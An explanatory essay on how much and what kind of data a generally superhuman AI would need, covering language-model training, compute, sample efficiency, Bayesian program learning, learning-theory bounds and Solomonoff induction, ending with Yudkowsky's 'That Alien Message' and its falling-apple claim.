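# How much data a superhuman AI would need, and what data, computing power and algorithms each contribute

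## What does it mean to say that an AI needs data?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its largest 2026 model on 33 trillion tokens, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A token is the unit in which these models read text, about three quarters of an English word. The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person takes in roughly 200 million tokens of speech and writing between birth and adulthood. On those figures, the model was trained on about 165,000 times as much language as a person takes in while growing up. The psychologist Frank (2023) had earlier estimated the difference at a factor of ten thousand to a hundred thousand, in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*.

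Whether an AI that outperforms people would still need such quantities of data depends first on the kind of superhuman system. A narrowly superhuman system is better than the best people in one field, as chess programs have been for decades, while a generally superhuman system would be better than them in nearly all intellectual work. A chess program needs experience of chess and can generate as much as it needs by playing against itself. A general system would have to become competent at contract law, protein chemistry and running a payroll, and nobody can simulate those as exactly as a game of chess.

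"Needing data" is the harder half of the question to define, because people use the phrase for several different quantities. These are hard to tell apart without knowing how a language model is made.

### From text to a working model

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, using a fixed vocabulary of common character strings. A frequent word usually gets its own token, and a rare word is split into pieces. Vocabularies differ between developers, so token counts are only roughly comparable. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a model that is particularly strong in Korean, gives a training set of 12.5 trillion tokens. Some of that model's tokens span several words, so the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers compared. A discrepancy of 20 per cent matters to an engineer, but it is negligible next to a factor of 100,000.

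The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then looks up the token that came next and computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. For example, if "Paris" follows "The capital of France is" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. The penalty would be 4.6 if the probability were 0.01, and zero if it were 1. The loss is the average of these penalties over a body of text, so a lower loss means better predictions.

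Some researchers instead quote perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a model compresses text, because predictable text takes fewer bits to store. Dividing those bits by the number of bytes in the text also avoids the tokenizer problem, since the number of bytes doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens. The AI company Magic does this in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It measured about 0.40 bits per byte for DeepSeek's largest model on a set of recent research papers. Uncompressed text takes eight bits per byte, so the model's predictions could be used to compress those papers to about a twentieth of their size.

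Training changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its neural network. After each batch of text, an algorithm works out which direction of change in each parameter would have lowered the loss, and shifts the parameter slightly that way. DeepSeek's batches held at most 94.4 million tokens, so training on 33 trillion tokens took at least about 350,000 rounds of adjustment. DeepSeek's model has 1.6 trillion parameters. K3, a model in the Kimi line from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion and was the first model of that size whose parameters anyone can download (Kimi, 2026).

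A pretrained model learns whatever grammar and geography it has because they lower the loss, and nobody writes them into its parameters. OpenAI's 2019 *Better language models and their implications* gave an early demonstration that a model trained only to predict text could also translate, summarise and answer questions in a rudimentary way, with no training specific to those tasks. Since then, "training data" for a language model has mostly meant text in general, whereas earlier systems needed worked examples of the specific task.

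A pretrained model continues text. To make it do a job, developers next fine-tune it on a smaller set of good examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a verifier checks whether each attempt succeeded, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek trains separate specialists this way for mathematics, coding and other fields, and then merges them into one model. A simple rule or a set of software tests can serve as the verifier when answers are easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek has a model grade the attempts against a written rubric.

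Patel suggests thinking of reinforcement learning as a way to manufacture data. The developer uses computing power to generate attempts and check them with a verifier, then trains the model to predict the good ones. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will produce some successes to learn from, but one that solves it once in a billion tries will produce practically none. Patel gives this as the reason AI companies still pay human experts for demonstrations in one field after another. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, so it does not measure what models learn there, which includes solving science problems and writing code.

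Once the model is in use, its parameters normally stay fixed, but it can still learn a task from material in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. DeepSeek's model accepts prompts of up to a million tokens, enough for several long books or a large amount of code. The research organisation Forethought, in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), judges in-context learning to be much more data-efficient than training from scratch, though it still has "some pretty big weaknesses". One limitation is that what the model learns does not carry over to the next conversation unless somebody saves the material or later trains the model on it.

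### Data and training compute

Data is only one of the inputs to this process. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, and for pretraining there is a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. Making the prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

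DeepSeek's largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for any given token. The model is a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 384 specialised blocks, and a routing mechanism sends each token through only six of them, plus one block that every token uses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that in this design the amount of computation depends on the number of active parameters, while the capacity to store knowledge depends on the total number. Training on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10^24, operations. Using the total number of parameters would overstate this by a factor of about 33.

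The formula covers only pretraining. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that pretraining once made up 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute. Developers now also use significant amounts of compute for reinforcement learning and for generating synthetic data, which is training data that a model or a program produces. For models developed this way, the formula gives only a minimum for the total compute.

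Arguments about data easily turn into arguments about compute, because training a model of a given size on twice as many tokens takes twice as much compute. Reinforcement learning also links the two, since it uses compute to generate new training examples.

### Three senses of "needing data"

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Patel even offers it as one definition of intelligence. But a figure for sample efficiency means little unless we know what the learner started with. The 2026 essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the same network design can look extremely wasteful with data when training starts from random parameters, and remarkably quick to learn when it starts from a good pretrained model. Such a starting point is called a prior, meaning what a learner assumes, or how it weights the possibilities,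 before it sees the data.

The word "data" can also refer to at least three different quantities, so it helps to label each one and say which is being counted.

- **Lifetime data** is everything a system has ever trained on, from any source. The 33 trillion tokens are a figure of this kind, before counting anything from the later stages.
- **Fresh data** is the new real-world material a system needs in order to acquire one more skill, given all that it has learned already. Forethought treats this as the measure that matters for automating work: how much real-world data does an AI need to learn a job?
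- **Human-made data** is the part that people wrote, recorded or demonstrated, as opposed to the part that a model or program generated.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* observes that a frontier model can often use an unfamiliar API (the set of commands through which one piece of software uses another) correctly after reading its documentation once. If the documentation runs to 10,000 tokens, the new data for this skill is less than a three-billionth of DeepSeek's lifetime figure. Critics and enthusiasts can therefore quote very different numbers for the same system and both be right.

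AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, has almost the opposite profile. Its lifetime data was huge, about 40 million games against itself, but its human-made data was little more than the rules, because it learned from no human games. It also needed a lot of fresh data for each new game. A network that has mastered chess is of little use at Go, so the same learning algorithm has to start again from scratch to master Go.

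People disagree about how to count generated experience. In a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines later work proving that AlphaZero needed only 100 games with the real rules and could have played the rest "in its head". Byrnes would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how the system learns. That seems right for comparing machines with brains. A company with plenty of computing power but few real examples would care far more about the 100, and Byrnes grants that tricks for stretching scarce data are useful to such a company.

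Human-made and generated data are also hard to separate. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of openly published models, describes a pretraining mix with about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, so a token count in the trillions no longer implies that people wrote trillions of tokens. But the language models that generate such text have generally learned from human writing, so much of a new model's knowledge can still come from human-made data even as that data becomes a smaller share of what it trains on.

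### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought distinguishes three things a developer may lack when short of data: quantity, quality and coverage. Quantity means more of what the developer already has, such as more encyclopedia articles or more programming exercises of the same difficulty. Quality means data that teaches the same skills at a higher standard. Adding expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems would raise quality, as would removing bad material. Coverage means data on knowledge and skills that are entirely missing from the existing data.

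Coverage is the easiest of these to overlook, because a dataset can contain many results of a skill but almost nothing that shows how the work is done. In Forethought's example, a model may have been trained on a great many finished financial spreadsheets but never on the sequence of steps an analyst takes to build one. Another trillion tokens of finished spreadsheets would increase the quantity of data, but those steps would still be missing.

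An AI that is superhuman only at a particular game can get the data it needs fairly easily. It can generate as many games as it needs by playing against itself, the quality of those games rises as it improves, and the rules define the situations the data must cover. A generally superhuman system has no such closed world to practise in, and this matters most for coverage. The system would need data on each kind of work, or a way to learn new kinds of work from very little new data.

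Different readings of these facts lead to three positions on the larger question. The first is that large datasets are essential because capability comes mainly from data. Patel calls data "the real driver of progress" in today's systems, while accepting that people learn from far less. The second is that only present methods need large datasets. The Wellesley College web page *AI Learning Efficiency* supports this view, saying that learning a language from only millions of tokens would require a departure from the language-model design. The third, Forethought's, is that data matters and its scarcity will slow progress, but that enough will be available because AI systems that do AI research will find learning algorithms that need no more data than people do.

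## Would a superhuman system inherit big data and probabilistic modelling?

Anyone who expects a superhuman AI to need enormous datasets is guessing which of today's techniques it will keep. Big data and probabilistic modelling matter most here.

The big data approach is to choose a model that assumes very little about its subject and make up for this with a very large number of examples. Its best-known defence is *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a 2009 essay by the Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira. One of the essay's examples is a program that removes an unwanted object from a photograph and fills the gap with a matching patch from another photograph. It did badly with thousands of photographs to choose from, but the same algorithm did well with millions. The essay argues that language works in much the same way. Simple models that counted word sequences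 in huge amounts of text tended to beat more elaborate models trained on less text.

How many examples a model needs depends on how much it assumes. In image recognition, a convolutional network has a built-in assumption that a pattern, such as an edge or an eye, means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. The Vision Transformer, a later design, mostly lacks this assumption and must learn it from examples. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) reports that the Vision Transformer did a few percentage points worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on about 1.3 million images. It did better after training on 14 million to 300 million images, so the built-in assumption helped only when data was limited.

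In probabilistic modelling, the modeller gives each hypothesis a prior probability and updates it using Bayes' rule. This means multiplying each prior by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The procedure does not require much data. If the prior is good, a single observation may rule out nearly every alternative.

A language model combines the two techniques. The probability that it gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities that it gives to each token in turn:

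P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The loss is the negative logarithm of this product, divided by the number of tokens. Lowering the loss therefore means making the training text more probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood estimation. A language model is a probabilistic model trained this way on trillions of tokens.

Language models lack explicit hypotheses. Nobody can read a model's parameters as a list of claims about the world, and training produces one setting of those parameters rather than a range of settings weighted by probability. "Inheriting probabilistic modelling" could therefore mean only that a future system outputs probabilities, as language models already do, or it could mean that the system weighs explicit hypotheses by Bayes' rule, which would be a real change.

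### The parity argument

People run together two arguments about what a superhuman system would inherit. One concludes that big data would give it an advantage, and the other that it could not do without big data. The argument about advantage, which can be called the parity argument, goes like this:

1. Computers already do some things far better than people, such as searching huge datasets and calculating probabilities exactly.
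2. An AI that matched people in general learning would run on a computer, so it would have these abilities as well.
3. Having them would not make it any worse at general learning.
4. So an AI that merely matched people in general learning would, from that moment, be better than them overall.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* lists calculation and "searching large databanks" among the tasks at which machines are already smarter than people. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), add that software is easy to duplicate and edit, and that it could reason with fewer biases. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) gives a longer list of advantages, covering hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and the built-in handicaps of human thinking.

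The first premise is weak because people have computers too. A chemist with a laptop can search a database of millions of compounds and get exact answers to long calculations. The machine should be compared with that chemist, and showing that it beats an unaided brain at these tasks is little evidence that it would beat someone with a laptop.

Computers are also more limited in what they can do with probabilities than the premise implies. If a hypothesis consists of 100 yes-or-no details, there are about 10^30 possible hypotheses, too many for any computer to go through one at a time. Computers can calculate probabilities exactly for small problems and for problems with a convenient structure, but they approximate the rest.

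The problem with the second premise is that a program doesn't become good at arithmetic just because the chip it runs on is. Language models run on chips that carry out trillions of operations a second, yet they can still get a long multiplication wrong unless they call a calculator program. Sotala argues similarly in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that someone running a simulation of a human brain could not enlarge its working memory just by installing more memory chips. A mind has to be organised to use its hardware's resources, and somebody has to do that extra work.

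Better replies to the objection about the chemist rest on speed, copying and direct access. Sotala noted in 2012 that a mind running just 10 per cent faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than an extra month of thinking each year. Copying seems more important. A person takes two or three decades to become productive, whereas anyone with enough hardware can copy a trained program almost at once. As for direct access, a person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 190,000 years to finish the 33 trillion tokens in DeepSeek's training set. A search engine would help that person only with questions they thought to ask, but a model trained on the whole set can pick up regularities that nobody was looking for.

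Even these advantages have limits. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up from using n processors instead of one as

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

where f is the share of the work that the processors can do in parallel. If f is 95 per cent, the speed-up can never exceed 20, however many processors the owner buys.

The parity argument is reasonably strong when it relies on speed and copying, and much weaker when it relies on databanks and exact probabilities. It assumes an AI that already learns as well as people do. If that includes learning from as few examples, big datasets are a bonus rather than a requirement. Sotala's later paper describes an AI that can both absorb vast datasets and learn from "superhumanly small amounts of data". The argument for this possibility is that limits on the human brain, such as its energy supply and the width of the birth canal, have nothing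 to do with how efficient learning can be. That is a good reason not to treat the human level as a ceiling, but it doesn't explain how to build such a learner.

### The descent argument

The argument that big data would be a necessity can be called the descent argument:

1. The first superhuman systems will come from modifying the methods that developers use now.
2. Those methods make weak assumptions and need very large datasets.
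3. Modified methods will keep this need.
4. So the first superhuman systems will need very large datasets.

MIRI's FAQ makes a similar but weaker claim. It lists large datasets among the accumulating resources "that aid AI design", together with hardware, neuroscience and AI theory. Muehlhauser and Salamon go a little further and credit the greatest advances in speech recognition and translation more to massive datasets than to faster hardware or cleverer hand-written algorithms. Both texts treat data as something that helps people build advanced AI, but neither claims that the finished system would depend on it.

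The most influential support for the descent argument is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton finds the same pattern in the history of computer chess, computer Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped for a time. Then general methods that could exploit ever-cheaper computing power overtook the hand-built ones by a wide margin. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning.

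*The Bitter Lesson* is about computing power, though people often cite it as a case for more data. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 won mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions, which requires no training examples. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton raised the possibility that language models will turn out to be another instance of the bitter lesson, because they rely so heavily on human knowledge, and that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake them. The essay supports the first premise of the descent argument, because it favours general methods that scale, but it gives much less support to the third.

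That third premise is the weak one, because a system can use a technique without depending on it. Sotala's 2012 paper considers an AI that finds a paper describing a better version of a standard algorithm it runs, and switches to the better version. Such a switch can make a large difference. Sotala repeats a figure from a report by US presidential advisers, who found that computers became 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark production-planning problem between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Replacing a learning method that a whole industry has built on would take far more work than replacing a planning routine, which matters for whether a shortage of data could hold back AI that improves AI.

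A system can lose its predecessor's need for human-made data and still need a lot of lifetime data. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was trained on human games before it played against itself. Its successor AlphaZero used no human games, but it still needed a huge number of games against itself. The descent argument refers simply to "data" and so does not distinguish between the two kinds.

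### Handwritten characters from one example

If the need for big data comes from weak assumptions, stronger assumptions should reduce that need. Two experiments tested this directly, and both used explicit probabilistic models.

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) compared people and machines at learning new handwritten characters. Its dataset, Omniglot, contains images and pen strokes for 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems. In the main test, a participant saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time.

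Their model, Bayesian Program Learning, treats a character as a small program for drawing it. The program joins basic pen movements into strokes and places each stroke in relation to the earlier ones. Running it again with slight random variation in the movements produces another example of the character. Given a new image, the model searches for the drawing programs that best explain it under Bayes' rule. It then checks which of the 20 candidates those programs could most plausibly have produced.

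Before the test, the model learned from 30 other alphabets which pen movements and arrangements are common. Lake and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the images from those alphabets. They repeated the experiment with two smaller sets of five alphabets each.

| Learner | Errors after 30 alphabets | Errors after 5 alphabets (two sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
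| Convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |
| People | 4.5% | not applicable |

Cutting the background data by five-sixths nearly doubled the network's errors but barely affected the model with strong assumptions. That model could also draw new examples. When judges had to say which of two sets a machine had drawn, they were right 52 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

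The result is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) notes that the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate, so the human figure is probably too high. More importantly, the Bayesian model learned from recordings of people drawing, while the networks learned only from finished images, so some of its advantage came from more informative data rather than better assumptions.

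The researchers also supplied much of the model's knowledge. They built in the facts that people draw characters with a pen, that a stroke begins when the pen goes down and ends when it lifts, and that ink follows the pen. Lake and colleagues describe these causal representations as "prewired", though they think a more ambitious model might learn them. The model still lacked any representation of symmetry, parallel lines or the fact that the crossbar on a 7 is optional.

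Neural networks with more data later overtook the Bayesian model at the recognition task. The 2019 progress report lists a network with an error rate of 1.5 per cent, less than half the Bayesian model's. Its developers had turned 964 background characters into 3,856 by rotating them, and had also distorted the images. However, another leading network, trained on only five alphabets, got about 30 per cent wrong. By then, no new system had attempted all five of the original tasks, which included drawing new examples and inventing new characters. A large enough dataset could therefore replace the hand-built assumptions for recognising characters, but it had not yet done so for the wider set of skills.

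*Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) reports strong performance at recognising and generating characters from a single example, without learning from other alphabets. This result challenges the idea that the task requires background training. The designers still had to decide how the system would represent a shape, and that decision is a kind of prior.

### Video games in a few hundred moves

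In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) extended the same idea from recognising characters to the larger task of playing video games, where a learner has to find out the rules, decide what to try next and plan ahead. They used 90 simple games and 300 human players, with 20 people playing each game. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so nobody could guess from a picture that a key opens a door. Their program, EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), played the games in the same form.

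EMPA describes each game as a short program in a specialised language, which specifies how each type of object moves, what happens when two types collide, and what wins or loses the game. It uses Bayes' rule to score possible descriptions against what it has observed. It then brings together types of object that it has not yet seen touch, because those collisions are the most informative. Meanwhile, it simulates the game under the most probable description and searches for a sequence of moves that wins.

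Tsividis and colleagues measured efficiency by multiplying the fraction of levels completed by the number of levels completed per move. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency, in either direction, on 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN, a standard reinforcement learning program based on a neural network, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in fewer than 1,000 moves. Double DQN took 250,000 moves to finish two levels and had not finished the others after a million.

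The explanation is largely that EMPA only had to consider games its language can describe. With ten types of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 of these, but picking out one takes only about 125 yes-or-no answers, so a few hundred well-chosen moves can be enough. EMPA gives every description the same prior probability, so all its prior knowledge of the rules lies in what the language can express.

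The researchers supplied that language, which was also the one used to write the games. They gave EMPA 14 possible kinds of interaction, such as destroying, teleporting or collecting. They also built in the assumptions that objects affect each other only by touching and that a game ends when the number of some type of object reaches zero. EMPA received a list of objects and their positions, so it never had to interpret raw images. The right description was nearly always among its hypotheses. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the approach would work as well in environments that fit the language less closely. They also warn against treating Double DQN as a serious rival, since its design includes no such background knowledge.

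Their own tests also show that good hypotheses were not enough. When they replaced EMPA's planned exploration with largely random exploration, it failed at many of the games, about as often as Double DQN did. EMPA therefore needed less data partly because it selected which data to collect.

### Letting a language model write the theories

*The Bitter Lesson* would predict that systems like these do well in a small domain and then fail to grow. EMPA roughly fit that prediction. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Bayesian calculations were slow and that its language, limited to rules about pairs of colliding objects, was hard to extend beyond simple arcade-style games. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) also describes scaling up this kind of learning as still "challenging".

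Researchers have since avoided part of the problem by having a language model propose the theories. TheoryCoder, the system in the 2025 paper, has a language model write a Python program that predicts what each action will do. Whenever a prediction fails, the language model gets the error and revises the program. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) combine many small programs like this, each with its own weight, into a single model of a game. They report learning workable models of two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, from a few observations. *WorldLLM* (2025) also keeps Bayes' rule. One language model suggests theories in plain language, Bayesian inference weighs them, and the best ones go into another language model's prompt to improve its predictions.

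This still leaves some work to be done by hand. TheoryCoder needed people to write its high-level concepts, such as "open door", for each new domain. Its successor, TheoryCoder-2, generates these concepts itself from a short prompt with a few toy examples, and Ahmed and colleagues found that it solved harder puzzles on which other language-model agents failed. But it still only works in environments that programmers can encode as objects with coordinates. Ahmed and colleagues also call it "sample-efficient", but they measure this by the number of tokens the language model processes, not the number of moves in the game. On the simplest puzzles, a language model that planned its moves directly used fewer tokens.

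These hybrids get their prior knowledge from a model trained on trillions of tokens, whereas EMPA got it from a team of researchers. They need little fresh data for a new game because the model has already been trained on a huge amount of lifetime data. That lends some support to a modest version of the descent argument, in which the first generally superhuman systems have big data somewhere in their history even if they learn each new task from very little. Undermining that version would require a system with comparably broad prior knowledge that came neither from researchers working domain by domain nor from an enormous training set. Bayesian Program Learning and EMPA avoided the enormous training set, but only within the narrow domains for which people had prepared them.

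## How little data could an ideal reasoner learn from?

EMPA could pick out one game from more than 10^37 with about 125 yes-or-no answers, because researchers had narrowed the possibilities beforehand. The arithmetic behind that figure sets a minimum on the data that any learner would need, even a perfect one.

### Counting data in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each answer rules out half the remaining possibilities, so 30 answers are enough to single out one hypothesis among about a billion (2^30).

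Bayes' rule gives the same count. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of one in a billion and predicts each observation with certainty, while its rivals together give each one a probability of a half. Every observation then doubles the odds in favour of the hypothesis. After 30 observations the odds are about even, and after 40 they are about 1,100 to 1.

Few real observations provide a whole bit of information. If a reasoner is 99 per cent sure of an answer, learning the answer provides 0.08 bits on average, so collecting 30 bits would take about 370 such questions. An exact repeat of an earlier observation provides no new information. Hours of video can therefore contain less information about a particular question than one well-chosen measurement.

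### How many examples are enough?

Training examples often arrive at random, not as answers to well-chosen questions. Learning theory has a standard bound for this case, which *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) treats as a partial answer to Hume's doubts about whether past experience can justify predictions. Suppose the truth is somewhere in a set H of hypotheses, and a learner picks any hypothesis that fits all m of its examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, that hypothesis will be wrong on no more than a fraction ε of new cases, provided that

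m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of hypotheses in the set. The proof is short. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases has a chance of less than 1 − ε of fitting one random example, and less than (1 − ε)^m of fitting all m. That is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives is below |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

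The table shows the result for a learner that must have at least a 99 per cent chance of being right at least 99 per cent of the time (ε = δ = 0.01).

| Number of hypotheses | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|
| 2^30 (about a billion) | about 2,500 |
| 2^1,000 | about 70,000 |
| 2^1,000,000 | about 69 million |

Every row requires the same accuracy. The rows differ only in the range of hypotheses the learner considered possible before it saw any data, and this difference alone raises the number of examples needed by a factor of about 27,000. The number in the first row is much higher than 30 because random examples are inefficient. A hypothesis that is wrong on one case in a hundred will fit most random examples. A learner that can choose its questions can ask directly about the cases where the hypotheses disagree.

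The bound gives a number of examples that is always enough, but a learner whose prior favours the truth may need far fewer. A learner can also have infinitely many hypotheses and still need little data, as Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). The amount needed depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is between a and b, otherwise no" can label two points in all four ways, but none can label three points in a row yes, no, yes. Their VC dimension is therefore two, and a version of the bound that uses this number in place of ln|H| gives a modest, finite answer. If the VC dimension is infinite, in some situations no finite number of examples is enough.

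Aaronson thinks the most serious weakness of this theory is its assumption that the test cases come from the same source as the examples. This assumption fits a student who prepares for an exam with last year's questions, but not Einstein, whose theory made predictions about kinds of phenomena that nobody had yet observed.

### What no free lunch rules out

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s show that a learner that makes no assumptions cannot learn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with a person who gets oatmeal every morning and tries to predict whether it will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Someone who always predicts "tasty" is right every time in one history, wrong once in three, wrong twice in another three, and wrong every time in the last. Every other method of prediction, including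 one that expects the opposite of whatever happened before, has the same record across the eight histories. If all the histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average.

These theorems assume that all histories are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) points out that this amounts to assuming that the training data carries no evidence about new cases, which is why learning fails. People often cite the theorems as proof that no general-purpose learner is possible and that each field needs its own, but they don't show this for a world where the past is evidence about the future.

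Real data is very unlike that world. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If every possible file is equally likely, the chance that a program can shorten one by even five bytes is less than one in 500 billion. Yet real text can be compressed a great deal, as when DeepSeek compressed research papers twentyfold. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that many fields share this kind of structure, so one learner that prefers simple explanations can do well in all of them. They turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, and networks designed for photographs still learned to make useful predictions from them. They also found that language models prefer simple number sequences, even before any training.

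The no free lunch theorems still show that every learner needs some assumption about the world, and that no assumption helps in every conceivable world. A preference for simplicity is still an assumption, but a very broad one.

### Solomonoff induction

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned that preference into an exact method in 1964. Solomonoff induction covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−length in bits), so each extra bit halves the weight. The prior probability of a string of data is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with that string. To predict the next symbol, the method compares the total weights of the programs that continue the string in each possible way.

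*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) uses the example of a long row of zeros. A two-line program can print zeros forever. A program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones has to count, so it is longer and starts with less weight. After ten zeros, both programs fit the data, but Solomonoff prediction predicts another zero because the shorter program has more weight.

The length of the shortest program that generates the true data limits this method's total loss. If that program is K bits long, its weight is 2^(−K), and the method's probability for the data never falls below that weight, however much data there is. As with a language model, the total loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the data, so the loss over all the method's predictions adds up to at most K bits. Each symbol to which the method gave a probability of a half or less adds at least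 one bit of loss, so if the true program is 1,000 bits long, there can be at most 1,000 such symbols.

Rathmanner and Hutter give a similar limit for data with some randomness in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). The total expected error, measured as the distance between the predicted and true probabilities, is at most the natural logarithm of one over the prior weight of the truth, or about 0.69 × K. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Marcus Hutter calls Solomonoff's original result of this kind the main justification for using the method on long, simple sequences.

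The bound limits how many surprises occur, but not how long they take to occur. Two theories may agree on everything a reasoner sees for centuries and then disagree about the orbit of one planet. Even an ideal reasoner would have to wait for that observation, although it would then change its mind quickly.

The method also depends on the programming language. With a different set of basic commands, "ten zeros and then ones" could have the shorter program. A translation program of fixed length lets any general-purpose language run programs written in another, so the choice of language changes K by at most a constant. That constant makes little difference over millions of observations, but it could determine the prediction when there are only a few.

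Nobody can run Solomonoff induction in any programming language. Adding up the weights requires knowing which programs will eventually output the data, and no general procedure can determine whether a program that has printed nothing for a trillion steps will ever print anything. One can only approximate the total by running more programs for longer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the running total for a string rises towards the right value, but one can never know how close it is. Neth adds that computable approximations don't always come to agree with each other as data accumulates, so the reassuring argument about the choice of language doesn't apply to them.

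Approximation can also destroy the guarantee on errors. A model with the lowest possible loss on sequences from many tasks predicts like a Bayesian reasoner whose prior is the mix of those tasks. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) extend this earlier finding to models that fall slightly short of the lowest loss, as all real models do. Averaged over the training mix, a small shortfall adds only a little error. In the worst case, the extra error is proportional to the shortfall multiplied by 2^K. For a task with K = 30, a shortfall of a thousandth of a bit could mean an extra error of around a million, compared with around 30 for the exact reasoner.

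In the bad case, a model predicts well except after some opening that is extremely rare in training. The flaw barely affects the average loss, but it affects every attempt at a task that always begins with that opening. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models can do well on benchmarks and badly in unusual situations. It is also a reason to collect or generate extra data for rare but important tasks. An exact reasoner would not need that extra data.

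### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known claim about how little data a superhuman reasoner would need comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story set in a world where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to flicker in a binary code, at about one bit a second. The first message is 4,194,304 bits long, and the second starts ten years later. By then, physicists have two leading theories, one of which is that the first message shows objects in a five-dimensional space. The first 128 bits of the second message fit that theory and count against the other. The people in the story represent a fast-thinking AI, and the slow, rather dim aliens sending the messages represent us.

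Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using evidence efficiently. He claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence" watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". The AI might even guess the theory from one frame that showed a bent blade of grass. People often leave out the qualification about Newtonian mechanics. The 2023 essay *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, for example, omits it when quoting the passage.

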